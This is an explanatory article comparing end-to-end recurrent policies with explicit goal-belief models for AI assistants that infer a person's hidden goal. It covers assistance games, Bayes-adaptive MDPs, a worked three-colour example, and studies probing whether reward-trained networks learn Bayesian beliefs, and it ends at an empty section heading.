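# Explicit goal beliefs versus end-to-end recurrent policies in learned AI assistants

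## What does an assistant have to work out when it cannot see the goal?

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. An AI assistant needs it whenever it has to help before it has been told the goal. When a cook reaches for the bread, a kitchen robot cannot yet tell whether the cook is making a sandwich or a soup. When a user opens one folder after another, a file manager could save them several clicks if it could infer the destination.

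Researchers build such assistants in two main ways. The first is to train an end-to-end recurrent policy, a neural network with a memory that is rewarded in simulation when the job goes well and has to learn from that reward how to use the person's earlier actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, "recurrent" refers to the memory, and "end-to-end" means that one training signal shapes everything from input to output. The second is to add an explicit goal-belief model, a component that outputs a probability distribution over the goals the person might have, and to make the choice of action depend on that distribution. Both designs face the same problem, which can be stated exactly and, in principle, solved exactly.

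### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described the problem as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which an agent sees the current state, acts, earns a reward and lands in a new state. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recast the problem as a two-player game, which most authors now call an assistance game.

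The players are a human and an assistant who act in the same environment. Before play starts, chance draws a starting state and a goal θ from a prior distribution that both players know. The human sees θ and the assistant does not. At each step both players see the state s, the human takes an action a, the assistant takes an action u, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, u). Both players score the same reward, R(s, a, u; θ). The aim is a pair of policies that makes the expected total as high as possible, with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards:

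J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ; θ) ]

θ can be anything that determines the reward. In the cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018), θ is one of two recipes. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025), it is the complete plan of a house in a Minecraft building game. In the conversational setting of *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), it is the user's intent in ordinary language.

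The assistant's policy takes in the history of all states and actions so far, which contains no rewards. In simulation, designers know θ and can use the reward to train the assistant. With a real person, the assistant's only evidence of the goal is the person's behaviour.

Because the assistant shares the human's reward, it learns to help satisfy the human's wants rather than copy them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that learns from a person's morning habits that the person wants coffee should fetch coffee, not want it for itself. The assistant also needs no separate bonus for curiosity. Knowing θ helps it earn more reward, so a reward-maximising policy will look for evidence about θ exactly when the reward gained from that evidence exceeds the reward given up to get it.

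### Fixing the human

The full game is harder than it looks because the human can teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the human first makes two items (two paperclips, two staples, or one of each), and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Suppose θ = 0.52. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. A human who makes one of each gives up 0.04, but if the robot reads that choice as rough indifference, it makes 50 of both, worth 50. The human's best choice when acting alone therefore leads to a lower total when the robot is learning from it.

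The human's best behaviour depends on what the assistant will conclude, and the assistant's conclusions depend on how it expects the human to behave. One can still turn the game into a single planning problem, in which a planner picks the assistant's action and a rule that assigns the human an action for every possible goal. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of goals. In the cooking game each player has four options (bread, meat, tomato, nothing), so two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 combinations per step, and ten recipes would give over four million. Malik and colleagues avoided this growth by computing the human's best reply to each plan of the assistant instead of listing every rule the human might follow, but planning over the assistant's uncertainty still takes a lot of computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan,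 Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game in which the assistant observes only the human's actions. These algorithms approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best joint policies would earn, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable.

Most work on trained assistants avoids all this by fixing the human's behaviour. The designer picks a human model, a policy π_H(a | s, θ) that gives the probability of each human action for each state and goal, and holds it constant. The person then becomes part of the environment. In Malik and colleagues' simplified cooking task, the cook picks ingredients based only on the recipe she wants and what is already on the counter, so only the robot's policy remains to be chosen.

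The remaining problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for an agent that cannot see part of the state and has to act on clues. Here the hidden part is θ, which stays constant through the episode, and the clues are the human's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an assistance POMDP and credit the proof of the equivalence to Shah and colleagues (2020). A policy that solves it is a best response to that particular human model, but it is not guaranteed to work well with people who behave differently. For this reason, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests its assistant on simulated users who differ from the assistant's internal model of them.

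Finding the best way to help is hard in general, even when the user's hidden goal never changes. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete even when the environment has no randomness, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Their proof relies on a user whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Real users mostly head for what they want, and Fern and colleagues expected simple methods to do well with them.

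### What the assistant should believe

Suppose the assistant has watched the history h. For any candidate goal, the probability of that history is a long product with three sorts of factor in it: the human's action probabilities, the assistant's own action probabilities, and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the first sort changes with θ, since the assistant cannot see the goal and the environment works the same way whatever the goal is. The rest cancel, and Bayes' rule leaves

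b(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × π_H(a₁ | s₁, θ) × π_H(a₂ | s₂, θ) × …

where P(θ) is the prior and the sign ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This distribution is the belief. The assistant need not store the whole history to compute it. Fern and colleagues update step by step: multiply the old belief in each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have done what the human just did, then rescale. If the assistant sees only the resulting states, it sums over the actions that could have produced them.

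The current state and the belief about θ are enough to act optimally, because the history affects future reward only through the current state and what it reveals about θ. If two histories end in the same state with the same belief, every plan has the same expected reward after both, so no policy gains by telling them apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the full game, where the best pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's belief. The Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest expected reward under the prior, including the value of gathering information.

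All of this depends on the assumed human policy π_H. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how much, using an example in which a robot and a human build one of two Tetris shapes. The first block gives the robot no information, because any placement is equally likely under both goals. With two blocks down, the first shape needs its next block at the side, while the second can take it at the side or on top. A robot that models the human as an expert working alone gives a side placement probability 1 under the first goal and ½ under the second. If the robot initially gives the first shape probability 0.3, a side placement raises this to 0.46, and the robot still builds the second shape. Whenever its starting belief in the first shape is under one third, a human who wants that shape can do nothing to stop this robot from building the second. A robot that expects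 the human to choose actions for what they convey treats the same side placement as decisive evidence for the first shape.

### Three colours

The arithmetic can be worked through in a simplified variant of ColorGrid, a grid world in which a human and an assistant collect coloured blocks. The goal colour is red, blue or green, each with probability one third. The assistant can wait and watch, or it can collect one block, which scores +1 if the colour is right and −1 if it is wrong, and ends the game. At each step the human moves toward the goal colour with probability 0.8 and toward each of the others with probability 0.1.

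If the assistant assigns probability p to a colour being the goal, collecting that colour has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half.

| Human's steps so far | Red | Blue | Green | Value of collecting the likeliest colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| red | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.60 |
| red, red | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.015 | +0.94 |
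| red, blue | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| red, blue, red | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | +0.75 |

With no evidence, the assistant can only collect at random, which loses a third of a point on average. One step toward red makes red worth collecting. After one step toward red and one toward blue, each has a probability of 0.47, so collecting either loses slightly on average.

The 0.06 understates the advantage of waiting over collecting at the tie. If the assistant may watch one more step and must then collect or give up, waiting at the tie is worth 0.65, because the next step will probably break the tie in favour of red or blue. After a single step toward red, the same option is worth 0.62, against 0.60 for collecting at once, so the assistant should wait only if the penalty for delay is below 0.02. With two further steps to watch, the value of waiting rises to 0.84. The value of an action now depends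 on what the assistant might learn later and on what it would then do, and calculations of this kind make large POMDPs computationally demanding to solve.

### Counting is enough

In the three-colour game, the order of the human's steps is irrelevant. Each step toward a colour multiplies its odds against either rival by 0.8/0.1 = 8. If the human has stepped n_red times toward red, and likewise for the others, the belief in red is

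8^n_red / (8^n_red + 8^n_blue + 8^n_green)

Three counters therefore hold everything the assistant needs. An assistant that collects as soon as collecting has positive value can follow an even simpler rule, taking whichever colour is ahead and waiting if the lead is tied. It then acts correctly on the belief without computing a probability.

A recurrent network is well suited to this. It processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector of numbers called its hidden state. At each step it uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state from the old one and the latest observation, then computes its output from the hidden state. The common LSTM (long short-term memory) network adds gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. In the example, three hidden units would be enough, each adding one when the human steps toward its assigned colour. An output layer that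 multiplies the counts by 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8, then exponentiates and normalises them would give the exact belief. An output layer that picks the colour with the highest count would perform just as well, and nothing in the network would be labelled as a belief.

Counting also works in a less artificial case. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a robot that helps a person choose repeatedly among options ("arms") with different average payoffs. The robot sees the person's choices but never the payoffs. If the person knows the payoffs well enough to pick the best arm more often than any other, and chooses independently each round, then a robot that always plays the person's most frequent choice has a finite total expected loss however long the game lasts. The expected loss of an agent that has to learn the payoffs for itself keeps growing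 with the logarithm of time. The robot's guarantee doesn't hold when the person is still learning and greedily repeats whichever arm has done best so far, because person and robot can then settle on an inferior arm and never leave it. The person's choices in that case depend on past luck, which a count of choices doesn't record.

The three-colour rule depends just as much on its human model. If the human instead steps toward the goal colour with probability 0.4 and toward each other colour with probability 0.3, one step toward red gives a belief of only 0.4 that red is the goal, and collecting it is worth −0.2. When the other two colours are level, red is worth collecting only once it leads by three steps. A network that learned in training to collect the leading colour would still do so with this human, even after a single step.

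A small network could play the game well, but training may not produce one that does. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017. PPO runs the current policy in many copies of the environment at once. For an assistant, this means that in each copy a goal is drawn, the human model acts on it, and the network responds. PPO then estimates whether the rewards after each action were higher or lower than expected. It makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, while limiting how far the policy moves in one update. It then discards the data and starts again. PPO is "model-free", meaning it never builds a model of how the environment or the human works.

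Nothing in this loop signals to the network that a hidden goal exists. The network receives a score at the end of a game and has to connect it to a step the human took some time earlier. Early in training it collects more or less at random and scores −1/3 on average, while a network that never collects anything scores 0. The first improvement within reach is therefore to collect nothing. Tracking the human's steps raises the score only once the network also acts on what it has tracked.

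### The same structure with unknown tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning, the study of agents that must adapt quickly to a new task from a familiar family, uses the same mathematics. A robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen does not know where the stove is, and its uncertainty about the task corresponds to an assistant's uncertainty about θ. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes the standard treatment, which replaces the environment's state s with a "hyperstate" (s, b) that also includes the agent's belief b. The reward of an action in a hyperstate is its expected reward under the belief, and each new observation updates both the state and the belief. The result is an ordinary, fully observed MDP, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose best policy is the Bayes-optimal policy of the original problem.

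For the three-colour game, the hyperstate is the set of beliefs in a row of the table, and the expected reward is the 2p − 1 in the last column. The only real difference from meta-learning is the evidence. A meta-learning agent usually infers the task from its own rewards, whereas an assistant infers the goal from another agent's actions, so its belief is only as good as its model of that agent.

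Solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP exactly is feasible only in small cases. Beck and colleagues point out that an agent need not solve it explicitly, since the history contains all the information in the belief. A recurrent network trained on reward alone could in principle encode the belief in its hidden state and act optimally on it. RL² trains a network this way. The network takes states, actions and rewards as input, and because its weights stay fixed during a task, it adapts only through its hidden state. Beck and colleagues warn that such networks are hard to train when an agent must explore at length before it can benefit from what it finds.

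### From no stated belief to a full one

Designs range from RL², or for an assistant a recurrent network trained with PPO against a human model, to the architecture of Fern and colleagues, which does not learn to infer goals. It applies Bayes' rule to a list of possible goals and then scores each action by its average value over those goals, as if the goal were about to become known. This shortcut ignores the value of gathering information, but it is usefully cautious, because doing nothing often scores best when the assistant is very unsure of the goal. Someone also has to supply the list of goals and a model of the user, which is feasible for folders on a computer but much less so for houses in Minecraft.

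Between these ends lie several mixtures, and they differ in what trains the memory and in what the choice of action can draw on.

| Design | What trains the memory | What the action draws on | True goal as a training label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end recurrent policy (RL²) | reward | hidden state | no |
| Extra goal-prediction head | reward and goal prediction, or prediction alone | hidden state, sometimes the prediction | yes |
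| Latent belief (variBAD) | prediction of rewards and next states | mean and spread of a learned variable | no |
| Predictor plus planner (AssistanceZero) | several prediction losses, including the goal | search over predicted outcomes, or a policy that imitates it | yes |
| Bayes' rule plus planner (Fern and colleagues) | nothing to train | computed belief | no, but needs a list of goals |

A goal-prediction head is an extra output trained by supervised learning to predict the true goal from the history. The goal is privileged information, available in simulation but not at deployment. The head may only shape the hidden state, or the policy may also use its prediction as input. Beck and colleagues describe variants of the second design. Some give the policy the layer just before the prediction, because that layer can contain more information about the network's uncertainty than the prediction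 itself. Some stop the reward signal from updating the predictor, so that the reward and prediction objectives do not push its weights in different directions.

A latent belief can be learned without goal labels. In variBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning), the network compresses the history into a distribution over a learned variable, which is trained to predict the task's rewards and next states. The policy receives the distribution's mean and spread, so it can act differently when the spread is wide. The variable need not correspond to any goal that a person could name.

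Of the trained designs, the separate predictor with a planner represents the goal most explicitly. In AssistanceZero, one network has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a distribution over goals, and a prediction of the human's next action. A tree search uses the last two to simulate the consequences of each possible action, and the policy output learns to imitate the result of the search. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this split because they suspected that PPO struggles to learn goal prediction and action together from one noisy reward.

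AssistanceZero has explicit goal beliefs, but its network is also recurrent and, like RL², carries a hidden state from step to step. The two methods differ in whether the weights that maintain that state are trained on goal labels, whether an explicit distribution over goals is used to choose actions, and whether a planner looks ahead.

A label gives the network something to learn from at every step, including steps when it does nothing and earns nothing. But Beck and colleagues note that training for anything other than reward can reduce reward, and that a task description may include facts that don't affect what to do, like the amount of oxygen in the kitchen. In the three-colour game, a predictor would learn to distinguish a belief of 0.97 from one of 0.88, although the assistant should collect red in both cases.

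## Does a policy trained only on reward learn Bayesian inference?

In theory it does, as long as training finds the best policy the network can represent. In practice, researchers have trained recurrent networks that act almost exactly like Bayesian agents on small problems with known solutions. On other problems, networks with enough memory to track the hidden state failed to learn to do so from reward, and most of them scored badly. Most of this work uses slot machines, mazes and counting puzzles, and hardly any involves a person with a goal, so it applies to assistants by analogy.

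### How training games carry out Bayes' rule

A network that learns the three-colour game is never given Bayes' rule, but the frequencies in its training data follow it. Suppose it plays 300,000 games, 100,000 for each goal colour, and waits through the first two steps of each. If the goal is red, the human steps first toward red and then toward blue with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which gives 8,000 games. The probability is the same if the goal is blue, which gives another 8,000. If the goal is green, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which gives 1,000. Red is the goal in 8,000 of these 17,000 games, or 47%, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave. Collecting red at this point earns +1 in 8,000 games and −1 in 9,000, an average of −0.06. A network that learns the average reward of each action after each history therefore learns values that already take into account how likely each goal is.

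Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, call such samples "Bayes-filtered" and turn the observation into a general argument. Training on tasks drawn from a distribution maximises

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) × E[ return | θ, π ]

This sum runs over goals, but one can sort the same games by history instead. By the definition of conditional probability, P(θ) × P(h | θ) equals P(h) × P(θ | h). After a history h, then, an action u contributes

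Q(h, u) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) × E[ return from here on | h, u, θ ]

weighted by how often h comes up. A policy that maximises J must pick an action with the highest Q after every history that it reaches, and a policy that does so is Bayes-optimal by definition. The return "from here on" includes whatever the policy will do with later evidence, so the value of information is counted too. The policy's own choices affect which histories come up. They don't affect the mix of goals within any one history, because the policy's action probabilities cancel, as they did in the formula for the belief.

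Prediction is the simplest case. A network predicts each symbol of a sequence from an unknown source, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came. Its average loss is lowest when its predictions match the mixture of all the sources, weighted by their priors. The mixture's prediction for the next symbol weights each source by its posterior probability given the symbols so far, so the best predictor adapts as the sequence continues. However long the sequence, its total extra loss compared with a predictor that knew the true source never exceeds log(1/P(θ*)), where P(θ*) is the prior probability of that source. With three equally likely sources, the limit is log 3, or about 1.1.

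The network does not need to compute a posterior to do this. Ortega and colleagues describe such systems as behaving "as if" they had a probabilistic model. They also make the stronger claim that the network's memory comes to track sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that is as useful as the full history, like the three counters in the colour game.

### RL²

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) applies the argument directly. It draws a new task for each trial and gives the agent several episodes on it. The network receives the state, its previous action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its hidden state between episodes and loses it when the trial ends. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole trial. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) independently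 set out the same scheme, with the task distribution as the prior. No term in the objective rewards exploration or inference. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that early exploration is useful only because it raises the reward of later episodes in the same trial.

Duan and colleagues tested the idea on multi-armed bandits, slot machines whose arms pay out with unknown probabilities. They drew each probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared the trained network with several standard methods. The most informative comparison is with the Gittins index, which gives the Bayes-optimal choice when the game goes on forever and later rewards are discounted.

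| Arms | Pulls | Random play | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network can slightly outperform the Gittins index in short games because the index is optimal for endless games, and Duan and colleagues could only approximate it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network falls clearly behind, achieving about 88% of the index's advantage over random play. When they trained the same architecture by supervised learning to copy games played with the index, it matched the index, so the architecture could represent the better strategy but reinforcement learning had not found it.

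### What the argument assumes

The result depends on the training prior. Suppose red is the goal in 90% of training games, and blue and green in 5% each. After one human step toward blue, the probabilities are 0.67 for red and 0.30 for blue, so a perfectly trained assistant still favours red. A second step toward blue raises blue to 0.77. A goal that never came up in training has a prior of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Ortega and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the "realisable" case, in which the true source is one of those the system trained on. For an assistant, the human model is also part of the prior, because the simulated human produced the games that the averages run over. The argument gives no guarantee about people or goals outside that distribution.

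Whether the policy learns Bayesian inference also depends on convergence. The derivation applies to a policy that maximizes J, and doesn't establish what a policy does when it is only partly trained or has settled at a local optimum, such as never collecting anything. In the 50-arm bandit, training stopped short of the maximum.

The network also needs enough memory to hold the sufficient statistic. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (study described below) replaced the recurrent network with one that received only a fixed window of recent steps, and short windows hurt performance badly. A window as long as the episode recovered almost all of the lost performance on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off below the recurrent network's.

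Exploration is the condition most likely to fail in an assistant. A network learns the value of an action after a given history only if it reaches that history and tries that action. In the colour game, a policy that always collects on its first move ends the game before the human's second step, so it gathers no data on the value of that step.

### Acting like a Bayesian, storing the belief, using it

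People who say that a recurrent agent does Bayesian inference implicitly may mean that its behaviour matches a Bayesian agent's, that its hidden state contains a belief from which the right decoder could recover the goal probabilities, or that it uses the stored belief, so that changing the belief would change the action. The optimality argument above establishes only the match in behaviour. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the activity of such agents works as a belief state, and offered illustrative experiments in support.

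Good behaviour does constrain the memory somewhat. Classical theory shows that a belief is enough for optimal action, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies when an agent needs one. The agent in Nayebi's theorems makes yes-or-no bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two histories call for opposite bets, each with a favoured outcome at least ½ + γ likely, but leave the agent's memory in the same state. The agent must then bet badly after one of them. If such confusions occur with probability q, the agent loses at least a fraction q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ) of the success rate it could have had. If the favoured outcome is 90% likely (γ = 0.4) and a tenth of cases involve confusions, the loss is at least 4.4%. An agent that loses less must confuse such histories less often.

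The constraint covers only distinctions that affect a bet. Nayebi constructs two environments with different underlying probabilities but the same best bet on every question, so you can't tell from even perfect play which probabilities an agent has stored. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives a more extreme example in which every state looks the same to the agent, so the best policy doesn't depend on how the environment moves between states, and nobody can recover those dynamics from the policy.

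An agent has more reason to track probabilities when the stakes vary. Nayebi also lets the agent choose between a bet and a lottery with known odds, and repeats the choice at K different odds. The point at which the agent switches gives an estimate of its probability for the bet, with a mean squared error of at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is its average loss. With ten lotteries and perfect play, the typical error is 0.05 or less. By the same reasoning, an assistant that sometimes risks opening the wrong folder and sometimes risks deleting one has a reason to store a graded belief. If every mistake is equally bad, it can often do without one.

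A belief can be decoded from a recurrent network that doesn't use it. A large network with random, untrained weights usually reaches a different hidden state after each different history, so a flexible enough decoder could compute the belief from that state. Researchers call this a reservoir effect, and it complicates most attempts to look for beliefs inside networks.

Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from the hidden state. Its accuracy needs to be compared both with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer or probing an untrained network, and with the best accuracy the evidence allows. In the colour game, an ideal observer names the goal correctly 80% of the time after one human step, still 80% after two (because the second step often produces a tie), and 91% after three. A probe that scores 80% after two steps therefore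 matches the ideal observer, and its errors are not a sign that the network missed something. Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose its actions. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the action changes.

### Prediction tasks and bandits with known answers

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayesian agents on fourteen tasks with known solutions. Ten were prediction tasks. In one, each episode had a coin with a new unknown bias, and the network gave a probability of heads before each of 20 tosses. Others used three-sided dice, normal distributions with an unknown mean, and exponential distributions with an unknown rate. The remaining four were two-armed bandits with 20 pulls. The Bayesian solution to each task only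 has to track a few numbers. For the coin, it tracks two, one that increases with each head and one that increases with each tail.

The networks were LSTMs, with 32 units for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandit tasks. Only the bandit networks learned from reward, while the prediction networks had a supervised loss at every step, a much denser signal. So only four of the fourteen tasks directly test what a network can learn from reward alone.

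On the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the Bayesian agent the same observations and added up the differences between their predictions over each episode. On the bandit tasks, they compared total reward instead, because several policies can be equally good. They averaged over 500 episodes and ten separately trained networks per task, and found the two kinds of agent virtually indistinguishable. The networks had trained on 20-step episodes but still performed about as well as the Bayesian agent over 30 steps. The ten networks behaved differently from one another early in training, then converged on the same Bayesian behaviour.

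To compare the network's internal states with the Bayesian agent's, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if one can translate every state of B into a state of A so that A then passes through matching states and gives the same outputs. They trained a small network to do the translating and measured the errors in states and outputs on 500 new episodes. Before translating, they compressed the LSTM's hidden state of 64 or 512 numbers to as many principal components as the Bayesian agent has numbers in its state, between two and four. These components captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the hidden state in trained networks and 93% to 98% in untrained ones, so this compactness is no sign that a network has learned anything.

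When the Bayesian agent acted from states translated from the network's, its outputs almost matched the network's. The reverse test translated the Bayesian agent's state into a network state, filled in the remaining components with their average values, and read off the network's output. This match was noticeably worse on some tasks. The reverse test replaces the network's memory with one rebuilt from the belief, so it is the closest the study comes to an experiment on whether the network uses its belief.

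Mikulik and colleagues attribute the low score to extra detail in the network's memory. The Bayesian agent has the same counts after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different states, and no mapping from the counts can produce both. Nothing in training pushes the network to merge them. Filling in the average values may also have put the network into states it never normally visits, which would lower the score as a side effect of the test.

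Mikulik and colleagues also found a reservoir effect on the bandit tasks, where the translated states of an untrained network often fitted as well as those of a trained one. Showing what training contributed therefore requires comparing outputs as well as states. The behavioural result is strong and does not depend on the comparison of states, but the tasks are tiny. They limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it.

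### Mazes and mountains

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how much information a recurrent network's hidden state contains about the belief. They trained the networks by recurrent Q-learning, in which the network estimates the future reward of each action from the history and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In one environment, the T-Maze, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember the sign until it gets there. In another, the Mountain Hike, the agent climbs toward a summit with only a noisy reading of its altitude. In a harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

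Lambrechts and colleagues computed the exact belief for the maze with Bayes' rule. For the mountain they approximated it with a particle filter, which tracks a set of possible positions, moving them and dropping unlikely ones as evidence arrives. They then estimated the mutual information between belief and hidden state, which is how many bits one reveals about the other. To do this, they trained a second neural network to give high scores to a belief and a hidden state from the same moment and low scores to mismatched pairs. The better the network separates the two kinds of pair, the higher the estimate, which is a lower bound on the true mutual information.

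In a 50-step corridor, the agent can be in any of 102 combinations of position and layout, so complete knowledge amounts to 6.67 bits. The best policies reached about 6.5. In a 100-step corridor the maximum was 7.66 bits and the best policies reached about 7.0. No network below 5 bits earned the maximum return in either corridor. Across training, information and return rose together:

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
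|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both quantities grow during training and would correlate to some degree even if neither depended on the other. The comparison between types of recurrent network is more convincing. The LSTM had trouble reaching a high return in the mazes and had markedly less information about the belief than the types that succeeded. The maze without random moves tests memory more than inference, because remembering the sign and counting steps removes all uncertainty. But the pattern also holds in the versions with random moves and noisy altitude, which do involve uncertainty.

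In the mazes, Lambrechts and colleagues met the exploration condition by programming the agent's exploratory moves to go toward the far end of the corridor half the time, because random wandering would seldom get there when the corridor was long. An assistant's designer could do something similar only if they already knew what useful watching looks like.

They also added up to four variables that were irrelevant to the task, each drifting at random and with its own noisy reading. During training, the network's information about the relevant variables rose while its information about the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. With four irrelevant variables, the network still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

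An untrained network mixes every input into its hidden state, which is the reservoir effect. Training on reward then favors remembering the maze layout for 50 steps but not the drifting numbers, so the weights that carry irrelevant information are free to change. This agrees with Nayebi's theorems, in which agents need only the distinctions their tasks test. An assistant's hidden state should likewise come to separate a cook who wants a sandwich from one who wants soup, and lose details of the goal that never change how to help. Decoding the hidden state might therefore recover only the useful part of the goal.

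Mutual information counts every bit that a sufficiently powerful decoder could extract, including bits that the network's own output layer cannot extract. It also doesn't directly show whether the network represents its confidence as well as its best guess. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) tests a separate representation of confidence in a small game much like the three-colour one. The agent gets noisy readings of a hidden label and can either wait, at a penalty of 0.05, or guess, for +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The amount of noise is also hidden and varies from game to game. An agent that acted on a plain recurrent summary scored 0.924 on average, and one that acted on a running mean and a running uncertainty scored 0.919. In games noisier than any in training, the plain agent scored 0.643 and the other 0.650. Both gaps are within the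 spread between the three training runs, and an agent with no memory scored 0.909, so the game is a weak test of whether representing confidence separately helps.

### Networks that could learn the state and don't

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) was designed to catch failures and found many. Each task uses a small machine with a few internal states. At every step the machine receives a symbol, chosen by the agent about half the time and by chance otherwise, and changes state. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and earns 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the sequence must end with an even number of ones. Because the symbols completely determine the state, the agent has no uncertainty about the past and only needs to keep a correct running record. Tracking a belief about a person also requires handling uncertainty.

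A recurrent network trained with the true state as a label learned the tasks perfectly, even on sequences four times longer than those in training. When it was trained on reward alone, the outcome depended on the algorithm and the task. On parity, A2C, an older and simpler relative of PPO, stayed at 67% of the best possible success rate, the same as random play, even after five times the usual training. PPO reached about 80%. When the task was to keep a running number divisible by 3, PPO reached 94% of the best possible rate. With 11 in place of 3, it reached only 46%, although the network still learned the state perfectly from labels.

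Allchin then generated 153 random machines and trained five PPO agents on each. On 106 of the machines, a probe recovered less than half of the recoverable information about the hidden state. These failures included 86 of the 103 machines where no symbol ever merges two states into one, so the agent can never safely forget earlier symbols, and 20 of the 50 where some symbols do merge states. Allchin suggests that the cause may be difficulty in linking rewards to earlier choices. In parity, if even one symbol is picked at random after the agent's choice, the final count is as likely to be odd as even, so the reward gives almost no information about whether the choice was good.

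Agents rarely earned high reward without learning the state. Among the 106 that failed to learn it, the median agent reached 48% of the best possible success rate, and only two averaged 85% or more. This fits the optimality argument, which links good performance to keeping track of what matters but doesn't guarantee that training will get there. The result is also somewhat reassuring in practice, since an agent that hasn't learned the state will usually score poorly. But a low score doesn't show that an agent failed to learn the state. On one task, the probe read the state well while the agent reached 41% of the best possible rate.

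Allchin also edited hidden states. The method pushes the network's activity along the direction that the probe associates with a different state, then checks whether the agent's preferred action changes to the one that this state calls for. In seven policies that had learned with state labels, the action changed as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, against 0% to 21% for random pushes of the same size. Results varied much more among the five agents that learned one of the tasks from reward alone, where the edit worked in 4% to 47% of cases, against 4% to 7% for random pushes. A probe could read the state in these agents, but in two of the five the edit did no better than random. The test covers one task and one kind of edit, so the state may affect action along directions that the probe missed.

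An assistant's task is easier to learn than parity in one respect, because a person's actions keep giving evidence about one goal that doesn't change. Those actions resemble a channel that Allchin added to a counting task PPO often failed. The channel revealed the hidden state on about one step in ten and showed noise otherwise, and PPO then reached 90% of the best possible rate without any other help. How much a person's actions help depends on how often the person does something that only one goal would explain.

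### Beliefs about a partner

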